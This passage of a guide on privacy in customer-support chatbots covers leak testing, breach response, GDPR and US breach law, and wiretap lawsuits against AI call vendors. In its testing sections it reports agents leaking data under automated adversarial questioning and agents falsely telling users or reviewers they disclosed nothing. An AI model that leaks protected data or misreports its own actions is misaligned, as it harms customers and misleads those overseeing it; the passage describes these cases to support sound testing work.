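| Model | News topics, normal training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence test, normal training | Sentence test, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
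| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma ended up no better than guessing on the sentence test. Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four, lost the least, so larger models may lose less, but four small models aren't enough evidence to establish that. Zhao and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, and differential privacy at ε = 8 still reduced its quality more than most of the other methods did. Szep and colleagues found the training unstable, with results that varied a lot between runs.

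Differential privacy makes a support chatbot misunderstand many more customers, which is hard for most shops to justify, especially when synthetic conversations are available. It makes more sense for a bank or hospital that must learn from real records and needs a privacy limit it can state and defend.

### What providers promise about training

By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data, which should keep Ana's conversation out of the models it offers to everyone. A contractual ban like Nubank's is firmer because the customer can enforce it even if the default changes.

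Neither promise makes fine-tuning safe. If the shop uploads its transcripts to a provider and orders a custom model, that model can memorize Ana's phone number without the provider breaking either promise, because the shop requested the training. The provider's terms also don't bind the chatbot vendor, which may hold transcripts from several clients.

The shop should therefore get separate answers from the model provider and the chatbot vendor. Each contract should specify whether the company may train on the shop's conversations, whether other clients can use the resulting model, who at the shop can opt in, and what happens to a custom model when the contract ends. A company that promises not to train on conversations may still keep them, as OpenAI does in its abuse-detection logs.

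## Testing a chatbot for leaks

A company has to test its chatbot to find out how it actually treats customer data, because contracts and settings only describe how it should. The company has to do this before launch and again after every change. The tester needs a list of protected data, a definition of a leak, invented customers and a varied set of conversations. The tester also has to see everything the chatbot did, including what customers never see.

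### Protected data and invented customers

Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who receives the data. Tom must not learn Ana's address, but Ana and the carrier may. If the CRM contains a note calling Ana a refund risk, even Ana shouldn't see it. Each entry on the list should therefore name the data and the people who may receive it.

The tester then fills a copy of the system with invented customers, so that a leak harms nobody. Each customer should have distinctive details, such as a street name that appears nowhere else. A text search can then find that name in any reply, ticket or log. Researchers detect memorized training data in a similar way, by planting unique strings called canaries in it.

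Invented records can hide a flaw if they lack the overlaps found in real ones. A widely used benchmark (a standard set of tests) for retail agents has a lookup tool that returns the first customer with a matching name and zip code. This flaw never showed because no two customers in the benchmark shared both. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and tested 13 models on them. When the tool returned the wrong customer first, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and revealed some of that customer's data in more than nine out of ten. Two of the newest models still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

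Ana's shop should therefore invent two Ana Duartes, and perhaps a couple who share an address and a phone.

### What counts as a leak

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) distinguishes explicit leaks, in which the chatbot states the protected fact, from implicit leaks, in which it gives enough clues for someone to work the fact out. In one test, an agent mentioned a patient's prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly concluded that the patient had depression. A text search for "depression" could have missed this leak.

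The company also has to decide whether revealing part of a fact counts as a leak. When Zhao and colleagues masked house numbers but left street names visible, agents tried to identify the customer by reading out the possible addresses. They named the other customer's street in almost two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

Narrow yes-or-no questions make the results easier to judge. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea used them in a joint test of LLM agents doing ordinary office and support work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) recommends asking, for example, whether an email contained an access key instead of whether it contained "sensitive information." A language model judged the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with it on 405 of 408 questions in Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 in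 Korea's.

Some disagreements between the judge and the human reviewer involved agents that had not done their task. One agent was supposed to summarise reports and remove secrets from them, but read only the titles. The judge credited it with protecting the secrets. The human reviewer marked the question "not applicable," which is the better answer because the agent never had anything to leak. A chatbot that completes no tasks can get a perfect privacy score, so a company should report completed tasks alongside leaks.

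### Ordinary and hostile conversations

A test should include ordinary conversations because a chatbot can leak data even when nobody is attacking it. Baek and colleagues tested three models on 12 routine tasks, and each participating institute ran every task ten times per model. In one task, a customer whose laptop was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery question correctly every time but also broke at least one data rule every time. The protected information was commercial, but an agent that reveals prices under pressure may also reveal a person's address.

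Testers can hold hostile conversations with a chatbot to learn what a determined person could obtain from it. Das and colleagues automated these conversations. They gave an agent a task and one person's full profile, with each item marked to show whether the agent could disclose it. A second model tried to obtain a forbidden item, adapting its questions to the agent's answers, and a third checked for leaks. All three normally ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, and each conversation could last up to 100 turns.

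In the hospital scenario, the questioner obtained a patient's family medical history in 15 of 20 conversations (75%). An older attack that started afresh with every attempt succeeded in 15%. A questioner that planned several steps ahead succeeded in 65% of conversations, and in 90% when the researchers gave it a larger model. In ordinary conversations, the same agents usually finished within two to five turns and leaked nothing, so a company that tested them only with ordinary conversations would have approved them.

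The 75% comes from 20 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The audit is strong evidence that privacy instructions fail under pressure, but it doesn't measure the risk at a company that keeps the forbidden items out of the chatbot's context.

#### Longer conversations and more helpful models

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which neither side was attacking. The researchers built 4,410 test dialogues between pairs of agents, each holding the memories of an invented person. One agent contacted the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. The researchers measured how many of the necessary details the first agent shared and how many inappropriate ones it leaked.

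| Model | Needed details shared | Inappropriate details leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 40.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |

The study concludes that more capable models leak more, where "capable" means sharing more of the details a task requires. This has little to do with a model's size (the number in its name, in billions of weights), and the two smallest models leaked the most. The link between capability and leaking isn't strict. Llama 3.1 70B shared slightly more of the needed details than Qwen3 8B Thinking but leaked about a third less, so a buyer can benefit from comparing models.

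The study's best-known figure, a threefold rise in leakage between one turn and six, comes from a single model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, whose leakage rose from about 1.6% to 4.9%. Leakage from Qwen3 8B Thinking did not rise, and leakage from Llama 3.1 8B rose by 40% from a very low level.

Most models leaked fastest in the first turn or two, and later turns added to the total. But in one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, the risk from the questioner that planned ahead peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges, because that questioner approached the forbidden subject gradually. A test should include both short and long conversations. If the chatbot remembers customers, the test should also cover many separate conversations, since the extra leakage in the persistent-memory study built up slowly.

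The wording of the system prompt also affected leakage. An instruction to share only information appropriate for the recipient reduced Qwen3 4B Thinking's leakage over six turns from about 5% to 3%, but made little difference to four of the other models. A prompt that stressed finishing the task raised leakage by 39% on average, even though it also told the models not to share private information. A company that adds "resolve every issue" to its system prompt should therefore rerun its leak tests.

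### Tool calls, tickets and logs

A tester who reads only the chatbot's replies will miss data that leaks by another route, as it did through the email tool in Zenity's test. The tester also needs the logs, because the chatbot's account of its own actions can be false. In one of Baek and colleagues' refund tests, the agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, then listed them in a message to the customer and later reported that it had not revealed them. *AgentTell* (2026) describes the same problem in web-browsing agents. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions in which data leaked, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

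The tester should compare the recorded tool calls, including the text of every email and the fields of every changed record, with the list of protected data. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark that includes a support agent working with partly restricted CRM files, does this systematically. Of its 102 checks, 65 examine the state of the system and 37 examine messages.

Tickets need particular attention because an agent that opens one tends to repeat everything it has seen. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found more unnecessary personal data in tickets than in any other destination it reported, and much less in the original backend records. If Ana's chatbot passes a parcel problem to a human, the tester should check whether the ticket also mentions her mother's stay in hospital.

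#### Messages to other agents

A support agent may also send data to another agent, such as one run by the carrier. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, tested whether models are less careful when they believe the recipient is a machine. They gave invented records and a data policy to four models from 2024, and varied the description of the recipient and whether the reply was in plain text or JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. The table shows how many of the 3,464 replies leaked personal data.

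| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

The rates are high because the researchers designed the scenarios to extract data. In a set of scenarios without such pressure, the rate was 12%. The main result is the difference between recipients, which almost disappears in JSON.

In a follow-up test, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so a technical setting may make the model leak more whether or not the recipient is a machine. The same test on Llama 3.3 70B found no reliable effect, so the finding may not hold for the models companies use today.

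El Yagoubi and colleagues also cite a larger gap from their earlier benchmark, *AgentLeak* (2026), where the rate was 68.8% between agents and 27.2% in replies to people. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recipient, because the formats and systems also differed.

For a tester, checking every channel where data could leak matters more than knowing why it leaks. The shop should log messages between agents and search them for protected data, just as it searches the chatbot's replies. It can also give the carrier's agent a fixed form with fields for only the order number and delivery address.

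### Salesforce's confidentiality test

The best-known test of confidentiality in a CRM is *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Salesforce. They filled a Salesforce system with invented data and counted how often agents refused requests for three kinds of confidential information: other customers' personal data, internal business figures, and company secrets such as unpublished prices. The published scores cover 240 requests in a simulated company that sells to other businesses. The table shows five of the nine models.

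| Model | Refusals without a privacy instruction | With the instruction | With the instruction, over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Without the instruction, no model refused more than 2.9% of requests in either setting. With the instruction, the best model still failed to refuse more than a third of single requests, and most models refused less often in longer conversations.

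These rates measure how often the agents failed to refuse, not how often they leaked data. An agent that searched for a stranger's phone number and returned the wrong one would count as failing to refuse, although it revealed nothing. The agents could also run their own searches across the CRM, which a well-designed support chatbot can't do.

Huang and colleagues warn that the privacy instruction made the agents less able to do their work. For single requests, the effect was mostly small. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 38.8% to 33.1% of tasks completed, and two models improved slightly. In longer conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion rate fell from 26.1% to 15.1%.

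Salesforce's *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* points out that the test used a generic agent without the context from a company's own data and settings. This is a fair reason not to apply the scores to a finished product. But Salesforce sells such products, so a buyer should ask how the product performs on the same requests.

Newer confidentiality scores are hard to find, so it is unclear whether current models refuse far more often. The abstract of Huang and colleagues' 2026 journal version still describes confidentiality awareness as "near-zero." *CRMWeaver* (2025) tried two further models on the benchmark's business tasks, and *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) used its data with models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither appears to have repeated the confidentiality test. *Persuaded, Not Informed* also notes that access to the live Salesforce test system is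 restricted, which makes it harder for outsiders to rerun the test.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose Ana's shop runs 300 test conversations and finds no leaks. If the chatbot leaks in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that all 300 tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

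If a chatbot leaks nothing in 300 test conversations, its true leak rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. A chatbot that leaks in one conversation in a hundred would pass this test about one time in twenty. At that leak rate, 10,000 conversations would produce about 100 leaks.

Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Tests without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks in 10,000 conversations |
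|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true leak rate may be zero. The limits rise a little if the judge misses some leaks. In Das and colleagues' hospital tests, the automatic judge caught 28 of the 30 explicit leaks that people found. If a judge catches that share of leaks and finds none in 300 tests, the upper limit would be about 1.1%.

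More seriously, the formula works only if the tests are a random sample of real conversations. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers share a name with another customer, and the chatbot leaks in half of their conversations. The true leak rate is 1%. If none of the invented customers share a name, the shop could run 3,000 tests without a leak and calculate a limit of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit further without revealing the leak.

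Repeating a few scripts causes a similar error. By running ten scripts thirty times each, the shop can learn a lot about those ten situations, but it doesn't get 300 independent samples of what customers do. It would do better to draw its topics from redacted past conversations, in their real proportions and in every language its customers use.

Rare and hostile cases need their own tests and their own score. Das and colleagues' 75% is the success rate of a determined questioner, so it can't be multiplied by the number of customers to estimate leaks. A 1% limit from ordinary conversations also doesn't apply to an attacker, who will look for a situation where the chatbot fails and then repeat it.

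### What simulations leave out

Simulated customers sometimes behave in ways no real customer would. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the model playing the user began acting as the assistant. Other simulated customers invented booking details, which the agent then treated as real. Results also vary with how a laboratory builds the test. On the six Singapore-designed tasks, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's, although both used the same scenarios. A score from another organization's test therefore poorly predicts how the shop's own chatbot will perform.

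The most important omission from these studies is real access control. Das et al., Sharma et al. and El Yagoubi et al. all put the private data where the model could read it, with no login and no code to withhold it. Their studies show how models handle private data they already have, but not what a stranger could reach at a company that restricts each lookup to the logged-in customer. They also miss leaks that don't involve the model, such as those through open storage or a stolen token.

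#### Would capable models still leak more?

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks designed to prompt them to use forbidden tools. Even with a written list of permitted tools, the models chose a forbidden one in 4% to 37% of tasks, with no clear relation to their general ability. When software removed the forbidden tools before the models saw them, none of the models chose one. The models couldn't choose tools that had been removed, so the same would be true of a stronger model.

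Zhao and colleagues got the same result with customer records. In one version of their test, the lookup returned nothing until the customer gave a street that matched the account. The agents could then no longer open or reveal the account of another customer with the same name. They completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name, so the check did not measurably reduce task completion. However, the simulated customers were honest and knew their street. A real shop would need stronger proof of identity than a street name.

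The link between helpfulness and leakage should therefore disappear for records that code keeps away from the model. It may well remain for data the agent needs but must not share with everyone, such as the risk flags in the refund test. A more thorough agent may also include more of Ana's details in a ticket. Agents seldom check before sharing. In *EAIR* (2026), which tested ten models in simulated company departments, agents could ask whether a request was authorized but did so in only six of 90 episodes. None of these studies measured the link with and without access checks, so these are predictions.

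The shop can test its access rules without running a conversation. A programmer logs in as the invented customer Ana, calls the lookup tool directly with Tom's order number and confirms that it returns nothing. The shop then needs test conversations mainly for the data that the code lets through. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, so a company will have to put together such a test itself.

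### Repeating the test after every change

A new model version, an edited system prompt, an extra tool or a new field in the CRM can each invalidate earlier test results. The direct checks on access rules take seconds, so the shop can run them automatically before every release. Conversation tests take longer, and a small set can easily miss a new fault. If a change makes the chatbot leak in one conversation in 500, 300 tests have only about a 45% chance of catching it. The shop might run 300 after a small edit and 3,000 before it changes the model or adds a tool.

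The shop should turn every leak it finds, in testing or in use, into a permanent test, with invented details in place of the customer's. Otherwise a programmer may later remove the fix without knowing why it was there.

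## Responding to a leak and meeting legal duties

Suppose Tom Reed writes to Ana's shop at nine on a Monday morning to say that he asked the chatbot about his kettle and it told him the parcel was on its way to Ana Duarte at 9 Harbour Street. The shop can't tell from this whether the chatbot gave one wrong reply or has a flaw that exposes all 50,000 customers. It has to find out while preventing further harm, and if European law applies, it may have only until Thursday morning to report the leak.

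### The order of work

The shop should first switch off the function that leaked, here the order lookup. The chatbot can keep answering general questions from the help pages, but customers who need help with an order must be able to reach a person. If staff can't quickly identify which function leaked, they should disconnect the chatbot from all customer records.

Next, the shop should revoke any access an outsider might be using. Tom didn't break in, but somebody else may have. The shop should cancel the tokens that connect the chatbot to the CRM and to email, and log out everyone using an administrator's account. It can cancel the tokens in its own CRM without waiting for the vendor.

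*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists preserving evidence ahead of containing the damage, but its advice is for companies whose data has ended up in a public AI app. When a chatbot is still giving out addresses, containment should come first, because switching off a tool destroys no evidence. The shop should copy everything before rebuilding the server or clearing the chatbot's memory, because those steps do destroy evidence.

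The copy should include the logs, the transcripts, the system prompt, the tool settings, the search index and a note of which model was running. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so asking Tom's question again proves little. The saved context shows whether Ana's record reached the model. The shop should also suspend its scheduled deletions and ask the vendor and the model provider to do the same, since some of their logs may be kept for only 30 days.

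The shop can then work out whose data was exposed, notify the people and authorities it must, and repair the lookup. Before it switches the lookup back on, it should check whether anyone changed the chatbot. Wharton recommends asking "Was any model behavior altered?" after an AI incident. CodeWall's automated attacker entered a McKinsey database that contained 95 system prompts. An intruder could have rewritten them to change the assistant's advice without changing any program code. A shop that keeps dated copies of its system prompt, help pages and memory notes can compare them with the current versions in minutes.

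### Data within reach and data taken

After a leak, the shop needs to know whose data an outsider could have reached, whose data the chatbot fetched, and whose data left the system. These groups can differ greatly in size, and the shop can only tell them apart if it kept the right records.

Suppose that for 60 days, a programming mistake let any logged-in customer look up any order. The invented figures below show how the shop's count would depend on its records.

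| Records the shop kept | What the shop can establish | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whose orders someone could have looked up | 50,000 |
| Log of tool calls | Whose orders the chatbot fetched in another customer's conversation | 190 |
| Log of tool calls, and transcripts | Whose details appeared in the replies | 140 |

Without logs, the shop can't rule anybody out. It may have to either warn 50,000 people about a leak that affected 140 or warn nobody. The shop still needs to check the 50 customers who appear only in the second row, because the chatbot could have emailed out their details or copied them into a ticket.

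Many chatbots use a single account to open the CRM, so the CRM's access log shows the same user for every lookup. If the chatbot opened Ana's order for Tom, the log would record that the chatbot opened it, but not that it did so for Tom. The application therefore has to log the customer number from the session next to the record each tool returned.

A customer whose notice reports no evidence of misuse should ask whether the company had complete logs to search.

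### Who is responsible

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's instructions. Ana's shop is a controller because it chose to answer customers with a chatbot. The chatbot vendor and the model provider are processors as long as they use her data only to produce the shop's replies.

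Barberá's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) explains that a provider also becomes a controller when it keeps data for its own purposes, such as improving its model. The shop and the provider might then be joint controllers. Barberá thinks this applies to most services that run a model for other companies. That seems too broad for providers that don't train on business customers' data, although keeping logs for their own monitoring may also make them controllers.

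| Company | Usual role | What would change the role | Duty after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Controller | Little, since it decides to use the chatbot | Notify the authority, and the customers if the risk is high |
| Chatbot vendor | Processor | Training its own product on the shop's transcripts | Tell the shop without undue delay |
| Model provider | Processor working for the vendor | Keeping conversations for its own purposes | Tell the vendor without undue delay |

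The shop can't pass its responsibility to the vendor by contract. The GDPR requires it to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security and to bind them with written terms. If several companies are responsible for the same harm, Ana can claim full compensation from any one of them, so she doesn't have to work out which one made the mistake. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares.

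The GDPR also limits what the shop may do before anything leaks. Under its minimisation rule, a company may use only the data its purpose requires. A lookup tool that fetches Ana's address to answer a question about a delivery date probably breaks this rule, even if nobody else sees the address. The law also requires security appropriate to the risk, so a bank's chatbot needs stronger protection than one that gives out opening hours.

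### Reporting deadlines

#### Seventy-two hours in Europe

Under the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Only breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk are exempt. The definition of a breach covers accidental disclosure and unauthorised access as well as theft, so a company can't wait for proof that somebody copied the data.

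According to guidance from the European authorities, a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A vague complaint from Tom would justify a short investigation before the reporting period starts. A screenshot showing Ana's address would probably start the period at once. The shop can report what it knows by Thursday and send the rest later, which helps because counting the affected customers may take weeks.

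The shop must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. A stranger who knows that Ana bought a kettle can do little with her address. But if Ana had moved to escape a violent former partner, she could be in danger if that person saw the address. The shop usually doesn't know which customers are in that position.

The shop's 72 hours normally start when its vendor tells it about a breach, so a slow vendor delays the shop's response. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft three days after Salesloft had cancelled the stolen tokens. A contract can require the vendor to report a breach within a fixed limit, such as 24 hours, instead of "without undue delay". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check the current text of the law.

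#### State laws in America

Every US state has its own breach law, and which one applies usually depends on where the customer lives. After the Instagram takeovers, Meta sent notices to authorities in Maine and Nebraska. The statutes of four large states show how much the rules differ.

| State | What counts as a breach | Deadline for telling customers | When a vendor must tell the company |
|---|---|---|---|
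| California | Unauthorised acquisition of data | 30 days after discovery | Immediately |
| New York | Unauthorised access or acquisition | 30 days after discovery | Immediately |
| Florida | Unauthorised access | 30 days after the company has reason to believe there was a breach | Within 10 days |
| Texas | Unauthorised acquisition | 60 days after the company determines there was a breach | Immediately |

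Good logs are valuable because of the differences in the second column. If the shop can show only that a stranger opened a file, New York and Florida may already require a notice, while in California and Texas the shop can more easily argue that the stranger didn't acquire the data.

These laws also cover fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. They mostly apply to a name combined with more sensitive data, such as a social security number, a bank card number with its security code, or medical information. Ana's name, street address and order number would not be enough in any of the four states. The shop might therefore have to report Tom's complaint in Europe within three days and have no duty to report it in California.

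Chat transcripts make it harder to judge whether notice is due. A file of complaints about late parcels may contain a card number or a description of an illness, so the shop has to search the text before it can rule out notice. All four states generally exempt encrypted data if the key is safe, which is another reason to encrypt transcripts separately.

### How the European report rates a support chatbot

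The GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, its risks and how the company will reduce them. Barberá works through the risks for the imaginary seller of kitchen equipment. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, but starting an impact assessment is justified because the seller has a large customer database, nobody has checked the accuracy of its records, and the model may run in a country with weaker privacy protection.

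Barberá identifies eight risks:

- weak protection that leads to a data breach
- training data wrongly classed as anonymous
- harm to people's fundamental rights
- failure to respect customers' rights over their data
- reuse of the data for an unlawful purpose
- storage without a time limit
- unlawful transfer abroad
- collection of more data than necessary

Each of the eight risks gets a score from one to four on seven measures of probability and eleven of severity. The probability scores average between 2.0 and 2.3 for every risk, which counts as low. The highest score on certain severity measures sets the severity level, which is "significant" for every risk. Low probability combined with significant severity counts as high risk, so all eight are rated high.

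The scores are fictitious, but they show how much the risk level depends on the scoring method. The average severity is between 1.8 and 2.3, which would count as only "limited" on the same scale. If the average decided the level, all eight risks would be rated medium before the seller took any measures to reduce them. Using the highest score is more cautious, which is reasonable for privacy because one severe consequence can matter more than ten mild ones. But a method that gives eight different risks the same rating doesn't help a company decide which to fix first.

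The proposed treatment is more useful than the scores. The seller can't realistically avoid the risks or transfer them to someone else, and it isn't willing to accept them, so it reduces them at each stage of the data's path. It limits what customers can enter, restricts retrieval to approved records, and filters personal data out of replies. It also sets deletion dates, audits the companies that receive data, and checks that deleted data is gone from logs and backups.

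These measures lower the severity to limited and the overall rating to medium, which Barberá says is "not yet acceptable." The seller could add stronger access controls to make a breach less likely, or improve its monitoring and response plan to make one less harmful. It could also take out insurance, which would pay some of the costs but wouldn't protect customers' data.

The seller also sets testable limits. One is that the chance of re-identifying a person must stay below 1%. When the seller sets this limit, it should plan enough tests to support that figure.

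### Lawsuits over support calls

A company can face legal claims even if its chatbot never leaks. In the United States, callers are suing AI vendors under wiretap laws for listening to support calls and, in some cases, reusing them. Many of the suits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law that requires everyone in the conversation to consent. A caller can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, so a class action over 10,000 calls could in theory cost a vendor $50 million.

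#### Tape recorder or eavesdropper?

The main section of the law, section 631, doesn't apply to the parties to a conversation, so vendors and callers dispute whether a vendor counts as part of the company being called. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, traces the dispute to two older cases. Vendors compare themselves to the tape recorder in the first case, where a man recorded his own phone call and the court found no violation of section 631. Callers compare vendors to the friend in the second case, where a woman had a friend secretly listen to a call with her former husband and the court let the claim against the friend go ahead.

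Some judges treat a vendor as an extension of its client unless the vendor uses the conversations for itself. Others ask only whether the vendor is capable of using them. Judges have defended the capability test by pointing out that a separate clause already punishes people for using what they overhear, and that this clause would have little purpose if listening were illegal only when the listener then used the information. The friend's plans for the information also made no difference in the older case. But almost any cloud service could reuse data, so the capability test may cover vendors that never do.

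#### Taylor v. ConverseNow

Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in California and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice system run by ConverseNow, whose software answers calls for more than a thousand restaurants. Taylor alleges that nobody told her another company was on the line. ConverseNow says on its website that the millions of conversations it processes each month help improve its software.

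ConverseNow argued that it was only a tool that Domino's used, and that it couldn't have intercepted the call because Domino's had routed the call to it. It also argued that the call wasn't confidential, since "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." Taylor replied that the case was about her card details.

On August 11, 2025, Judge Susan Illston let all of Taylor's claims proceed. She adopted the capability test and noted that Taylor had thought she was talking to Domino's. She also accepted that a call containing personal and financial details could be confidential. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that ConverseNow broke the law. The status of the case in late 2026 is unclear.

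The restaurants may be at risk too, because Section 631 covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) warns companies that use such software about this liability.

#### Ambriz v. Google

*Ambriz v. Google* is about Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which answers support calls for other companies or assists their human agents. Misael Ambriz first sued over a call to Verizon. The judge dismissed that complaint in June 2024, according to Law360's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, but allowed Ambriz to amend it. Google argued that it merely supplied a software tool, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws*.

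On February 10, 2025, Judge Rita Lin let an amended class action against Google proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's capability to use the calls may be enough at this stage, whether or not it used them.

The dispute has since moved to consent. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers about recording and outside service providers, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports that the callers answered in August that Google needed to obtain consent itself and couldn't rely on its clients' policies. Google replied on September 10, accusing the callers of "striking concessions",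 according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). That is the latest reported step, and the judge has yet to rule.

#### Other rulings and new suits

Other courts have reached different results. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 ruling in which another California court applied the capability test to Invoca, a company that analyses support calls with AI. That case is going ahead. In January 2026, an Illinois court dismissed a federal claim against RingCentral, whose phone service transcribed calls to dental clinics, though the plaintiff may try again.

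The federal Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider that intercepts calls in the ordinary course of its business. The Illinois court found that transcription and AI analysis were essential to the service RingCentral sells. The federal law also generally requires consent from only one party, which can be the company the customer calls. Callers therefore have good reason to sue under state law.

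Defendants have had some success in California as well. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) presents a June 2026 ruling in a case against Papa John's and the technology company Cognizant as a sign that "the tide appears to be turning." The law firm writes for companies that defend such cases, and plaintiffs keep filing new ones. Levine (2026), in *Lawsuit*, reports a class action, not yet certified, against Pegasystems over AI that allegedly transcribed and analysed calls to U.S. Bank.

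Companies can face these claims over text chatbots too. The order in Taylor's case cites a suit over Salesforce's chat software that went ahead once the plaintiffs explained how Salesforce used conversations to train its models. It also cites chat cases that failed because the plaintiffs alleged no such use or described it too vaguely.

#### What callers should hear

A standard recording notice may not be enough. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in July 2026, a caller to a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded." The caller argues that this didn't reveal that an outside AI company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). The lawsuit quotes SoundHound's own privacy policy as evidence.

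A better notice would tell callers that another company's AI is handling the call and whether that company reuses what they say. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) advises getting and recording everyone's express consent before the AI starts processing. The timing matters because SoundHound's system allegedly receives the call before any human greeting plays. Ana's shop could play the notice from its own phone system and connect the vendor only after the caller agrees. Callers who refuse would need another way to get help, such as a human agent whose calls the vendor doesn't process.

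The shop can also forbid its vendor from reusing the calls. This ban helps the vendor remain a processor under the GDPR. In California, it removes the callers' strongest allegation, but a judge who applies the capability test may still ask whether the vendor is able to use the recordings. Technical limits, such as deleting the audio as soon as the call ends, would support the shop's case better than a promise alone.
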